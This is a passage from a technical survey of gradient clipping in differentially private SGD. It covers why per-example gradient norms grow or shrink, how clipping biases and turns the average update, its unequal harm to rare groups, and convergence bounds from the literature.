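The norm eventually fell in that run, so clipping alone mostly delayed the correction. Adding noise seems to prevent it. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an average gradient norm above 100 for the under-represented 8s under full DP-SGD. It describes a model that is far from converging but cannot move closer to the minimum, because clipping shortens the useful part of each update and the noise is about as large as the update.

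Gradients can also grow under strong privacy on ordinary, balanced data. In *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) compared SGD and DP-SGD on MNIST at ε = 0.4 over 5,000 steps. The gradient norm rose for a period under DP-SGD but not under SGD. They attribute this to clipping bias combined with noise that stays constant while the useful gradient should be shrinking. When they lowered both the threshold and the noise multiplier during training, within the same total privacy budget, the gradient norm became stable. This supports their account that noise late in training does harm, although their method also changes the amount of clipping.

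*DPIS* (2022), which proposes a private training method that samples examples by importance, also reports gradient growth in a recurrent network. The mean gradient norm increased several-fold during training on IMDb film reviews. The paper includes no non-private run for comparison, and gradients in recurrent networks can also grow in non-private training.

### The part played by cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, −log q, is zero only when the network gives the correct class a probability q of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large logits. Its gradient therefore keeps pushing the correct logit up and the wrong ones down, however well the network does. A squared-error loss on the logits has a finite target, so its gradient pushes a logit back once the logit passes that target.

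Cross-entropy also pushes logits up in non-private training, but the gradients usually shrink because the network comes to classify most examples correctly. In private training, many examples stay misclassified, and larger weights increase the gradient norms of those examples. Cross-entropy and noise can therefore reinforce each other, because the loss raises the logits while the noise keeps some of them wrong.

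In Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot's networks, the last layer's weights grew well beyond what noise would produce, which fits this account. Their replacement loss, which includes a squared error on the logits, prevented the growth and shortened the gradients. But the loss also penalises large pre-activations directly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cross-entropy. A cleaner test would keep the noise, clipping and architecture fixed, train without the penalty, and plot the weight norms under each loss. Their ablation study includes training without the penalty, but it compares only accuracy.

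### Curvature

Private training could also make gradients larger by moving the weights into regions where the loss is more sharply curved. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. At a sharpness of 20, moving the weights by 0.1 in the most sensitive direction changes the gradient by about 2. The same amount of noise would therefore produce larger gradients in a sharper region.

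Without privacy, full-batch gradient descent tends to increase sharpness until it hovers near 2/η. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than the last. Neural networks can still train near this limit, which is called the edge of stability.

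In *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, Hussain and Fang (2025) tested whether private training reaches the same state. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images in every step for up to 5,000 epochs, with C = 3 and ε of 16, 32 or 64. At the largest learning rate, 0.1, sharpness rose and then levelled off above the threshold of 20 at all three values of ε. At the smaller rates, it rose slowly and mostly had not levelled off when training stopped. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, none of the private runs reached the corresponding threshold.

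These results do not convincingly show that curvature causes gradients to grow. At each learning rate, runs with a smaller ε, and so more noise, had lower sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.1, the non-private run also settled near 40, well above the threshold of 20, so passing the threshold does not show that privacy made the loss sharper. Hussain and Fang suggest that privacy may only delay the rise in sharpness, because private training is slow, and that longer runs could reach the sharp solutions others have reported. They did not separate the effects of clipping and noise or track gradient norms, and even their smallest ε gives weak privacy by the usual standards.

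### Runs in which gradients shrink

Growing weights do not always increase the gradient norm. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, Anil, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters, at ε = 5.36. The gradient norm fell during training until noise dominated the updates. The researchers attribute the fall to the growth in weights, which in other cases increases the gradient norm.

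The effect of noise on gradient size depends on whether the network uses layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's pre-activations to a fixed mean and variance. Doubling all the weights of a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged. Each weight must then move twice as far to have the same effect on the loss, so the gradient is half as long. Noise that enlarges the weights therefore shrinks the gradients in a normalised layer, whereas it tends to enlarge them in an unnormalised ReLU network. Both effects harm private training. Small gradients, for example, are easily drowned out by the noise. To counter the growth of the weights, Anil and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, than in non-private training.

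They measured the norm of the gradient summed over the batch, which can fall because individual gradients become shorter or because they point in less similar directions. Their result shows that the signal weakened over time, but not that each example's gradient shrank.

Normalisation does not always reverse this effect. Watson and colleagues trained private ResNet-18 models with group normalisation, which also removes the effect of scaling a layer's weights. The weights grew, yet the gradients were longer than in non-private training, probably because the private models fitted the data worse and their larger output errors outweighed the shrinking effect of normalisation. Ponomareva and colleagues describe reports of exploding activations and of the opposite effect in normalised layers, and conclude that researchers do not agree on how to adapt an architecture to private training.

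*Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) tested the advice about weight decay while continuing to train a pretrained language model with privacy. Changing the weight decay made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model's weights change more steadily than those of a model trained from scratch. Another possibility, based on the drift formula, is that a run with a small learning rate or few steps never accumulates enough noise for weight decay to matter.

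*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) compares several clipping methods, including standard DP-SGD, and reports that clipping bias, the difference between the average clipped gradient and the true average, fell steadily during training. The paper attributes this to gradient norms that shrink as the model approaches a good solution. If all gradients had been growing in a fixed direction while the threshold stayed the same, the bias would have grown too. However, the paper infers the shrinking norms from the bias and does not plot them alongside it.

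Within a single run, gradients need not grow for every example. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the clipping threshold C set to the median gradient norm at the start. The median norms of different classes separated clearly during training. They then calculated each example's privacy loss from its own gradient norms instead of assuming that the norms always reached C. Most examples had lost less privacy than the worst case, so their gradients must have been shorter than C in at least some steps. Examples with a high final loss had generally lost the most privacy, so the long gradients belonged mainly to images that the network had failed to learn.

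Watson and colleagues, by contrast, observed that most per-example gradients exceeded the threshold throughout training. The choice of threshold may explain much of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues set the threshold C so that half of the gradients were below it at the start. A threshold like the 0.1 used by Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot can clip nearly every gradient from the first step, whether or not the norms grow later.

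## What clipping discards, and from which examples

Clipping a gradient g that is longer than the threshold C removes a vector pointing the same way as g. The length of this vector is the excess, ‖g‖ − C. As a share of the original gradient, this is 1 − C/‖g‖. With C = 1:

| Gradient norm | Norm after clipping | Excess removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
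| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 49 | 98% |

The three longer gradients all have length 1 after clipping, although the longest was 25 times as long as the shortest of them. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the removed part "clipping noise", alongside the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds on purpose. The name is a little misleading because clipping can only shorten a gradient, so its effects need not cancel over many steps, whereas Gaussian noise partly cancels because its average is zero.

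Clipping preserves a gradient's direction, which still carries a lot of information. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) contrasts gradients with loss values. It clips and adds noise to both, using the private loss values to choose a learning rate. A loss value is a single number with no direction, so losses of 2, 5 and 9 all become 1 when clipped at 1. The paper therefore treats clipping bias as the main obstacle for private loss values and the amount of noise as the main obstacle for private gradients.

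### How clipping turns the average gradient

Clipping can also change the direction of the batch average, sometimes sharply. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping threshold is 1, and the gradients in a batch are (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (3.33, 0.67), which points about 11° above the horizontal axis. Clipping shortens the first gradient to (1, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average becomes (0.33, 0.67) and its angle rises by 52° to about 63°. Without clipping, the first parameter would change five times as much as the second, but with clipping it changes half as much.

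If a batch contains only the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 10), the true average is (5, 5) and the average after clipping to norm 1 is (0.5, 0.5). Clipping removes 90% of each gradient's length but doesn't change the direction of the average, so multiplying the learning rate by 10 gives the same update as the unclipped gradients.

The two batches behave differently because of their clipping factors, cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A clipped step is the same as an ordinary step on data in which example i has weight cᵢ. In the two-gradient batch both weights are 0.1, so clipping only shortens the average. In the three-gradient batch the weights are 0.1, 1 and 1. Unequal weights can turn the average when the gradients point in different directions. If the gradients were (10, 0) and (1, 0), clipping would change their relative sizes but not the direction of the average.

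In real networks, how far clipping turns the average gradient depends on the task. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between the clipped and true average gradients in networks that outline structures in medical images. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and the 52° turn above has a cosine of 0.61. Most of the measured values were close to 1 across several clipping methods. However, the training runs used ε = 200, which is far too weak to be a useful privacy guarantee, so the weights had drifted less than they would under strong privacy. Better alignment also did not always improve segmentation, so the angle is an incomplete measure of how much clipping hurts.

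### What a learning rate can and cannot restore

When clipping shortens all gradients by the same factor, a larger learning rate compensates completely, even with noise. Suppose every gradient in a batch has norm 10. Training with C = 1, which removes 90% of each gradient, and a learning rate of 10η gives the same update as training with C = 10, which clips nothing, and a learning rate of η. The noise is proportional to C, so the larger learning rate scales it back up along with the gradients.

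Learning-rate searches are consistent with this. On Fashion-MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that the best learning rate for SGD was 0.107 without privacy and 0.332 with it, about three times as large. For Adam, which adjusts its step size to the size of the gradients, the best rate was only about 25% higher with privacy. They did not test whether clipping caused the difference.

In the three-gradient batch, by contrast, adjusting the learning rate restores very little. The true average has length 3.4, and the clipped average differs from it by a vector of length 3. Multiplying the clipped average by 2.8, the best possible rescaling, only reduces this difference to 2.7. Adam could do better, since it uses a separate step size for each parameter and the gradients here lie along separate axes. In a large network, though, different examples usually affect many of the same weights, and Adam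 receives only the noisy, clipped averages.

This error can also determine where training ends up. Barczewski and Ramon give an example in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, which proposes limiting the size of the weights instead of clipping gradients. They fit a straight line to points scattered around the true line y = ax + b, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the points lie 9 above the true line and the rest lie 1 below it, so the errors average to zero, and minimising the squared error without clipping recovers the true line.

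With C = 1, clipping shortens every gradient at the true line to length 1. Each point far above the line then has only as much influence as each point just below it, and there are nine times as many points below. The average clipped gradient has length 0.78 instead of 0, so training moves away from the true line and settles on one about 0.94 lower, close to the majority of the points. (Barczewski and Ramon report an upward shift, but their gradient formula gives a downward shift of the same size.) The learning rate affects how quickly training gets there, but not where the clipped average is zero.

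For a straight-line fit, clipping is equivalent to replacing the squared error with a loss that grows only linearly once an error is large. Statisticians sometimes choose such a loss to keep a few extreme points from dominating the fit. The clipped fit may be better if the points far above the line are recording mistakes, but if they are rare, genuine cases, the model has largely ignored them. Papernot and colleagues note more generally that a threshold set too low changes the objective that training optimises.

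Their comparison of activation functions suggests that retuning does not recover all the lost accuracy. After separate searches over the learning rate and other settings, private ReLU networks reached 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.2% for tanh networks. This gap is consistent with unequal clipping, but the activation function also affects how noise changes the network, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to clipping.

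Another idea is to store what clipping removes and add it back in later steps. According to *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), this takes much more memory and computation and adds variance. The stored remainder depends on private data, so the algorithm also has to clip it and add noise to it.

### Why the threshold is hard to set

Lowering the threshold C reduces noise but increases clipping bias. To see the trade-off in the three-gradient example, suppose the batch contains 1,000 copies of each gradient, so B = 3,000, and the network has a million weights, with these gradients non-zero in only two of them. The noise in the average gradient has standard deviation σC/3,000 per weight, so over a million weights the noise vector has a typical length of σC/3. For any C between 1 and 10, clipping shortens only the gradients of length 10, so the bias has length (10 − C)/3. Bias and noise are nearly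 perpendicular, so the total error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares.

| C | Clipping bias | Noise at σ = 1 | Total error at σ = 1 | Total error at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.75 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

At σ = 1, the total error is smallest at C = 5, where clipping still removes half of each long gradient. At σ = 2, the best threshold falls to 2, so stronger privacy justifies accepting more bias. The table describes the error of a single step, and a different threshold may give the most accurate model at the end of training. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) cites a theoretical analysis by Amin and colleagues showing that this trade-off between bias and variance is inherent in differentially private learning. Choosing C well can therefore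 balance the two but cannot eliminate both.

Once the clipping threshold C is below the length of the shortest gradient, lowering it further does not reduce the noise relative to the average gradient. Clipping then shortens every gradient to length C, so the average gradient and the noise both shrink in proportion to C. In the example with σ = 1, the clipped average is about 2.2 times as long as the noise and points at 63° whether C is 1, 0.1 or 0.01. Cutting C from 1 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a tenth. For this reason, some methods rescale every gradient to about the same length and treat C as part of the learning rate, as *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* describes.

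*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) shows the same scaling in an experiment on privacy attacks. The attacker knows every training example but one and has a list of candidates for the missing one. The attacker subtracts the known gradients from each noisy sum and checks which candidate's clipped gradient best matches the remainder. If clipping has shortened all gradients to length C, the match score for the right candidate has mean C² and standard deviation σC², so the attacker's chance of success depends on σ but not on C.

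Hayes and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images with two thresholds. At C = 0.1, the average gradient norm after clipping was 0.1 at every privacy level they tried, so clipping had affected every gradient. At C = 1, the average was 0.9 at ε = 1 but only 0.5 at ε = 40. Many gradients were shorter than the threshold at ε = 40, but DP-SGD still added enough noise to hide a gradient of length 1. For those examples, a lower threshold could have preserved the whole gradient with less noise.

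### What clipping costs when there is no noise

Clipping gradients without adding noise is one way to isolate the effect of clipping. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *DPMLBench*, a benchmark of private training methods. They trained four image networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD, with SGD plus per-example clipping, and with DP-SGD. The benchmark's standard clipping threshold was 4. Test accuracy was as follows.

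| Network | SGD | Clipping, no noise | DP-SGD, ε = 1,000 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 69.2% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 58.2% |
| ResNet | 69.7% | 57.4% | 65.9% | 53.8% |
| InceptionNet | 83.7% | 72.8% | 69.4% | 58.0% |
| VGG | 71.4% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 10.4% |

SimpleCNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy from clipping alone, as much as it lost under DP-SGD at ε = 8. InceptionNet also lost about 11 points from clipping, and another 15 when noise was added. VGG, by far the largest network with about 129 million weights, lost less than 4 points from clipping but fell to the level of random guessing at ε = 8. This fits the fact that the total length of the noise grows with the number of weights, while the length of a clipped gradient does not.

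These results probably overstate the lasting damage from clipping. Wei and colleagues compared private models with non-private ones trained with the same settings, and apparently did not retune the learning rate for the runs with clipping alone. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from shorter steps, which a higher learning rate could have corrected. The ResNet results also look odd, because adding a small amount of noise (ε = 1,000) to clipped training raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.9%. Differences in settings or chance variation between runs seem likelier explanations for such a large gain than the noise itself, although noise can sometimes help training.

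Clipping also removed information that an attacker could have used. Wei and colleagues ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given image was in the training set. They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clipping without noise cut the AUC from 0.78 to 0.52 for SimpleCNN and from 0.78 to 0.59 for VGG. They attribute the drop to reduced overfitting. If so, clipping discards some detail about individual training images that does not help the model on new ones. Clipping without noise still gives no formal privacy guarantee, because an attack designed for models trained this way might do better.

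Barczewski and Ramon measured clipping bias directly during training, using small two-layer networks on two tabular datasets, one of student records and one of census records for predicting income. As training went on, the average clipped gradient became shorter, but its distance from the true average gradient grew. This would happen if training settled at a point where the average clipped gradient is close to zero but the true average gradient is not. The bias at such a point is about as long as the true average gradient. Even with the best settings they found, clipping was still shortening a significant share of the gradients at the end of training.

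This result is the opposite of the steadily falling bias in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*. The results may differ because the models fit their data to different degrees. The networks on tabular data had at most about 2,000 weights, and people with similar records can have different outcomes, so some examples would probably keep large gradients no matter how long training lasted. Neither paper tested this explanation.

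Clipping bias can also be hard for the people training a model to detect. Barczewski and Ramon describe a group of data owners who each clip their own gradients and combine them securely, so that nobody sees anyone else's data. No participant can then compute the true average gradient, so the group cannot directly check whether clipping has changed the update's direction.

### Rare and hard examples lose the most

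Clipping shrinks the largest gradients the most, and these often come from examples the model misclassifies. Examples from a small group are more likely to stay misclassified because the model has had fewer chances to learn them.

In a batch with 990 common examples whose gradients have norm 2 and 10 rare examples whose gradients have norm 20, the rare examples account for about 9% of the sum of the gradient norms before clipping. Clipping with C = 1 lowers their share to 1%, the same as their share of the examples, so their longer gradients no longer partly make up for their small number. The common gradients shrink to a half of their original length and the rare ones to a twentieth, so the rare group learns as if its learning rate were a tenth of the common group's.

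Noise can also obscure the contribution of small groups. After clipping, n examples can add a vector of length at most nC to the sum, however long their original gradients were, while the noise in any single direction has standard deviation σC. The contribution of a large group whose gradients point in similar directions can easily exceed this, but that of a group with one or two examples in a batch may not.

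In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in their MNIST training set from 500 to 50 and found that private training could not learn the class at any ε below 10. At the batch size of their main experiments, an 8 would then appear in only about one batch in four. Even with longer training, the private model's accuracy levelled off below that of the non-private model. In an experiment with one under-represented class, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* reports that DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on the well-represented classes and by 68 points on the under-represented one.

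In the experiments of *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), clipping harmed some groups more than others mainly because it changed the direction of the update. The paper separates this effect from the change in the update's length. It finds that clipping does not put a group at a disadvantage if the direction stays nearly the same, even if that group's gradients are much longer than another's. If the direction does change, longer gradients make the harm worse.

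The three-gradient batch shows why, with the gradient (10, 0) as one group and the two gradients (0, 1) as another. A short step along the true average lowers the first group's loss at a rate of 9.8 per unit of distance and the second group's at 0.2. A step of the same length along the clipped average lowers them at rates of 4.5 and 0.9. Clipping cuts progress by more than half on the example with the long gradient and more than quadruples it on the others. A different learning rate would change both groups' progress by the same factor.

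A more recent analysis by Xu and Chen, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces the unequal harm in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In their model, each image has two patches. One contains a pattern that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. Every class has a common pattern and a rare one. They prove an upper limit on the test loss for each group, and the part of it due to privacy noise is proportional to 1/(γΛF). Here γ is the group's share of the training data, F is the length of the group's pattern divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise, and Λ is the clipping factor:

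Λ = C / (pattern length + typical length of the patch noise).

The model can therefore perform badly on a group because the group is small, because its pattern is weak, or because clipping shortens its gradients more. These factors multiply, so if two groups have equally strong patterns but one has half the data and half the clipping factor of the other, its noise term is four times as large.

The factors can also work against each other. A stronger pattern lengthens the gradient, which lowers Λ, but it also raises F. In their experiment on artificial data, Xu and Chen used patterns of length 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, with patch noise of typical length 2. The formula predicts harder clipping for the strongest pattern (Λ = C/6) than for the faintest (Λ = C/2.5). The groups with stronger patterns still had lower test loss, which the theory allows because ΛF is more than three times as large for the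 strongest pattern as for the faintest. The experiment cannot isolate the role of clipping, however, because the group with the strongest pattern also had four times as much data as the group with the faintest.

Their clipping factor also depends only on the size of the input, not on how wrong the network's prediction is. Xu and Chen's test on real data comes closer to accounting for this error. They trained a network on MNIST at ε = 3 with C = 0.1, and the digits it misclassified were mostly badly written. A non-private network would probably struggle with many of the same digits, so the test shows which examples are hard more clearly than how much privacy adds to the difficulty.

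*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* found that on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group than for the majority. A minority group can be easy to classify, and its gradients are then short enough to avoid being clipped.

Lowering the clipping threshold C can narrow the accuracy gap between groups. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that with a smaller C, the gap appeared only at stronger privacy levels. It attributes this to the lower noise that comes with a smaller threshold, since noise hurts small groups more. This explanation holds as long as many gradients are shorter than C. Once clipping shortens all of them, lowering C shrinks the useful part of the update along with the noise. Any further benefit would have to come from taking smaller steps, which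 a lower learning rate could provide just as well.

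## When the clipped average still points the right way

Private training often works even when clipping shortens nearly every gradient. Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot trained working image classifiers with a threshold of 0.1 and gradient norms of up to 100. Earlier analyses measured clipping bias by how many gradients exceed the threshold, or by how much clipping changes them. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) point out that these measures greatly overstate the harm a small threshold does in practice. Their paper, *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, instead examines how the gradients are distributed around their average, starting with two small problems on which clipping fails.

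### Two problems that clipping breaks

Both problems have a single parameter x. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between x and that example's target, so the gradient is x minus the target. Training without clipping converges to the average of the targets. The clipping threshold is C = 1, and there is no privacy noise.

Suppose the targets are −3, −3 and 9, so that the best x is 1. The gradients there are 4, 4 and −8, which add up to zero. Clipping them to length 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training lowers x, away from the best value. It stops at x = −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The true average gradient there is −3.5, and the loss is 22.1, compared with 16 at x = 1. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, but a higher threshold does. Training settles at −1 with C = 4 and at 1 with C = 8, which is the length of the longest gradient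 at the best value.

Now suppose the targets are −3 and 3, so the best x is 0. For any x between −2 and 2, one gradient is at least 1 and the other is at most −1. Clipping turns them into 1 and −1, which average to zero, so clipped training doesn't move x anywhere in this interval, although the true gradient at x = 2 is 2. In *Balancing Utility and Privacy*, Jiang, Hasan and colleagues (2025) call a place where the parameters stop updating despite a non-zero true gradient a "lazy region". In DP-SGD, the privacy noise would push x around such a region, and the clipped gradients would not pull it back.

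### Why symmetry cancels the bias

Write an example's gradient as g + ξ, where g is the true average gradient and ξ is that example's deviation from it. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that the deviations are symmetric, meaning that ξ is exactly as likely as −ξ. It concerns the inner product of g with the clipped gradient. If the average of this inner product is positive, a small clipped step lowers the loss. The theorem guarantees that

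average of ⟨g, clip(g + ξ)⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · min(‖g‖, ¾C) · P(‖ξ‖ < C/4).

The right-hand side is never negative, so when the deviations are symmetric, clipping cannot make the average step point against the true gradient. The progress the theorem guarantees is proportional to the last factor, the share of examples whose deviation is shorter than a quarter of C.

The proof pairs each gradient g + ξ with its mirror image g − ξ. If both are shorter than C, clipping does not change them, and they sum to 2g. If both are longer than C, clipping scales them to length C, so only their angles to g matter, and the cosines of those angles never sum to less than zero. If only one is longer than C, any member of the pair that points against g must be the shorter one, so the clipped sum still does not point against g. The argument also holds when the average gradient is large, because the clipped gradient's component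 along g can only grow as g gets longer.

Suppose the true gradient is g = (1, 0), the clipping threshold is C = 1, and two per-example gradients deviate from g by ξ = (3, 4) and −ξ. These gradients are (4, 4) and (−2, −4), which clipping shortens to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.45, −0.89). Their average, (0.13, −0.09), still has a positive component along g, but it is much shorter than g and points 36° away from it. Symmetric deviations alone therefore don't preserve the exact direction. If the deviations are equally likely in every direction, the components perpendicular to g cancel, and the clipped average points exactly along g.

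The problem with targets −3 and 3 satisfies the symmetry condition, since its deviations are 3 and −3. But no deviation is shorter than C/4, so the theorem guarantees only that the inner product is not negative. In the lazy region it is exactly zero, so training can stall even though symmetry prevents steps in the wrong direction. With targets −3, −3 and 9, the deviations are 4, 4 and −8, which are not symmetric, and clipping can produce a step in the wrong direction.

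Chen and colleagues turn the theorem into a convergence result by showing that, with suitably small steps, the average inner product over T steps shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T for any gradient distribution. If the deviations are symmetric and a fixed share of them is short, the true gradient must shrink too. For DP-SGD with d parameters and n examples, their bound has two terms. The first is proportional to √d/(nε), which matches analyses that assume gradients never exceed a known limit, and the second measures how far the deviations are from a symmetric distribution. When the second term is zero, clipping worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

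Some asymmetric distributions are harmless too. If deviations along g are more common than deviations against it, the imbalance speeds up training. Gradients can also form two clusters, one centred on zero, from examples the network already classifies well, and one centred on some other vector. After clipping, the gradients around zero cancel out, so the other cluster determines the direction of the average. A network that has learned most of its training data could plausibly have gradients like this.

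### Whether real gradients are symmetric

Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, using C = 1 and σ = 1.1. Checking symmetry in so many dimensions is intractable, so they plotted random two-dimensional projections of the per-example gradients. The plots were lopsided at first and became more symmetric during training. On MNIST, eight random projections made after the ninth epoch all looked roughly symmetric. The cosines of the angles between per-example gradients and the true gradient also fell roughly evenly on either side of zero.

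The projections are fairly weak evidence of symmetry. The researchers judged them by eye, and a random projection adds up so many coordinates that it tends to make any distribution look smooth and round. However, the lopsided plots from before training show that the method can detect some asymmetry.

The cosines could even be evidence against the reassuring interpretation. When clipping shortens every gradient to length C, the average step's component along the true gradient is C times the average cosine. If the cosines balanced around zero, training would make no progress. The progress must therefore come from a slight tilt towards positive values, too small to stand out in a histogram.

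The paper's appendix reports that none of the deviations measured on MNIST was shorter than C/4, so the theorem guaranteed no progress for the observed gradients. Chen and colleagues reply that the typical deviation was not much longer than C/4 and that the proof could use a looser cut-off. Most per-example gradients were close to zero and a few were very long, which they take as a hint of the two-cluster pattern. The theorem shows how clipping could be harmless, but the experiments do not establish that symmetry is why these networks trained well. Chen and colleagues also note that other researchers got the best results from recurrent language models with a clipping threshold of about 10, and suggest that gradients in such models may be less symmetric.

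### Adding noise before clipping

If symmetric deviations are harmless, one remedy is to add noise that makes them more symmetric. Chen and colleagues propose adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation k to every coordinate of each per-example gradient before clipping it. This noise is separate from the privacy noise and gives no privacy guarantee. They prove that the clipping bias then shrinks in proportion to s²/k², where s is the root-mean-square length of the deviations.

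Adding noise to each gradient before clipping works in a large network because the noise is long compared with the gradients. A noise vector with d coordinates, each with standard deviation k, has a length of about k√d. If that is much longer than any of the original gradients, all the noisy gradients have nearly the same length, and clipping shrinks them by nearly the same factor. The original gradients therefore largely keep their relative lengths.

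With targets −3, −3 and 9, adding noise before clipping with k = 10 moves the resting point from −2.5 to about 0.78, close to the best value of 1. However, the pull towards that point becomes weak, at about 0.07 per unit of distance compared with 1 without clipping. Chen and colleagues ran DP-SGD on both of their small problems and on a ten-dimensional one with 10,000 data points in three clusters. On all three, standard DP-SGD settled away from the best solution, while the version with noise before clipping reached it.

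The extra noise shrinks the useful step, and the loss grows quickly with the size of the model. The researchers calculated the clipped average's inner product with the true gradient when that gradient has length 10, C is 1 and all examples agree. Without the extra noise, the inner product is 10. With k = 1, it falls to 7.1 in 100 dimensions, 3.0 in 1,000 and 1.0 in 10,000. With k = 10, it is 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions. If the same trend continued, a network with 550,000 weights would keep about 1.3% of the useful step at k = 1, while the privacy noise would stay as large as before. The researchers tested the method only on artificial problems, and these numbers suggest it would work poorly on a neural network.

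### The error that remains without symmetry

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) drops the symmetry assumption and derives bounds for any clipping threshold. It assumes only that the gradient spread never exceeds some fixed s for any weights.

If s is zero, every example has the same gradient. Clipping then shortens each step without changing its direction, and it has no effect once the gradient norm falls below C. The only drawback is slower training. A clipped step moves the weights by at most ηC, so reaching a solution at distance R takes at least R/(ηC) steps. In a full-batch logistic regression experiment, clipping slowed training only by a constant factor as long as C was at least as large as the target gradient norm.

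When the examples disagree, clipped training may never reach a point where the true gradient is zero. The bound on the gradient norm includes an error floor of order

min(s, s²/C),

which neither more steps nor a smaller learning rate can reduce. The floor is tight in the worst case. For any threshold up to 2s, Koloskova and colleagues construct a problem on which clipped training can rest only where the true gradient norm is at least s/12. For larger thresholds, the corresponding figure is s²/(6C).

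Their construction uses a few outlying examples. Suppose that at parameter x, 99% of the examples have gradient x and the other 1% have gradient x + 2, with C = 1. The spread s of these gradients is about 0.2. The average loss is lowest at x = −0.02, but clipping removes about half of each rare gradient, so training settles at about x = −0.01. The true gradient there is about 0.0099, a quarter of s²/C. Even a threshold five times the spread leaves some error, because the few gradients that exceed it all point the same way.

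Lowering C below s slows training but does not raise the floor further. When C is above s, doubling it halves the floor but also doubles the privacy noise. The same floor applies to DP-SGD, and larger batches do not lower it.

The floor describes the worst dataset with a given spread, and a particular dataset can have a smaller error. With targets −3, −3 and 9 the spread is 5.7, so at C = 8 the formula gives 4, yet clipping at 8 causes no error. Still, Koloskova and colleagues observed a floor in experiments on an artificial quadratic problem with skewed noise and on logistic regression with one example per step. A smaller learning rate led to smaller final gradients without clipping, but not with it.

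These bounds describe the average over many training runs, and an unlucky run could end up worse. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, prove a bound that holds for a single run with any chosen probability below 1. The bound also covers gradients with outliers so extreme that the variance is infinite. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed a clipping threshold that grew with the number of steps, T, so the privacy noise would have to grow too. With a fixed threshold, they show that training approaches a neighbourhood of a solution at a rate of about 1/√T.

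The guarantee for single runs has a weaker bound on the remaining error. When the spread is finite and the threshold C is large, the floor on the squared gradient norm shrinks as 1/C, compared with 1/C² in the analysis by Koloskova and colleagues. For small thresholds, part of the floor depends on the initial loss and remains even if all the gradients are identical. The bound must be loose in that case, because clipping identical gradients only slows training. The single-run analysis also covers only batches of one example.

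### Long gradients and uneven gradients

A floor on the final error leaves open which way a clipped step points earlier in training. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, answer this by splitting the average clipped gradient into two parts:

average of clip(g + ξ) = λg + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ 16λ · min(s, s²/C).

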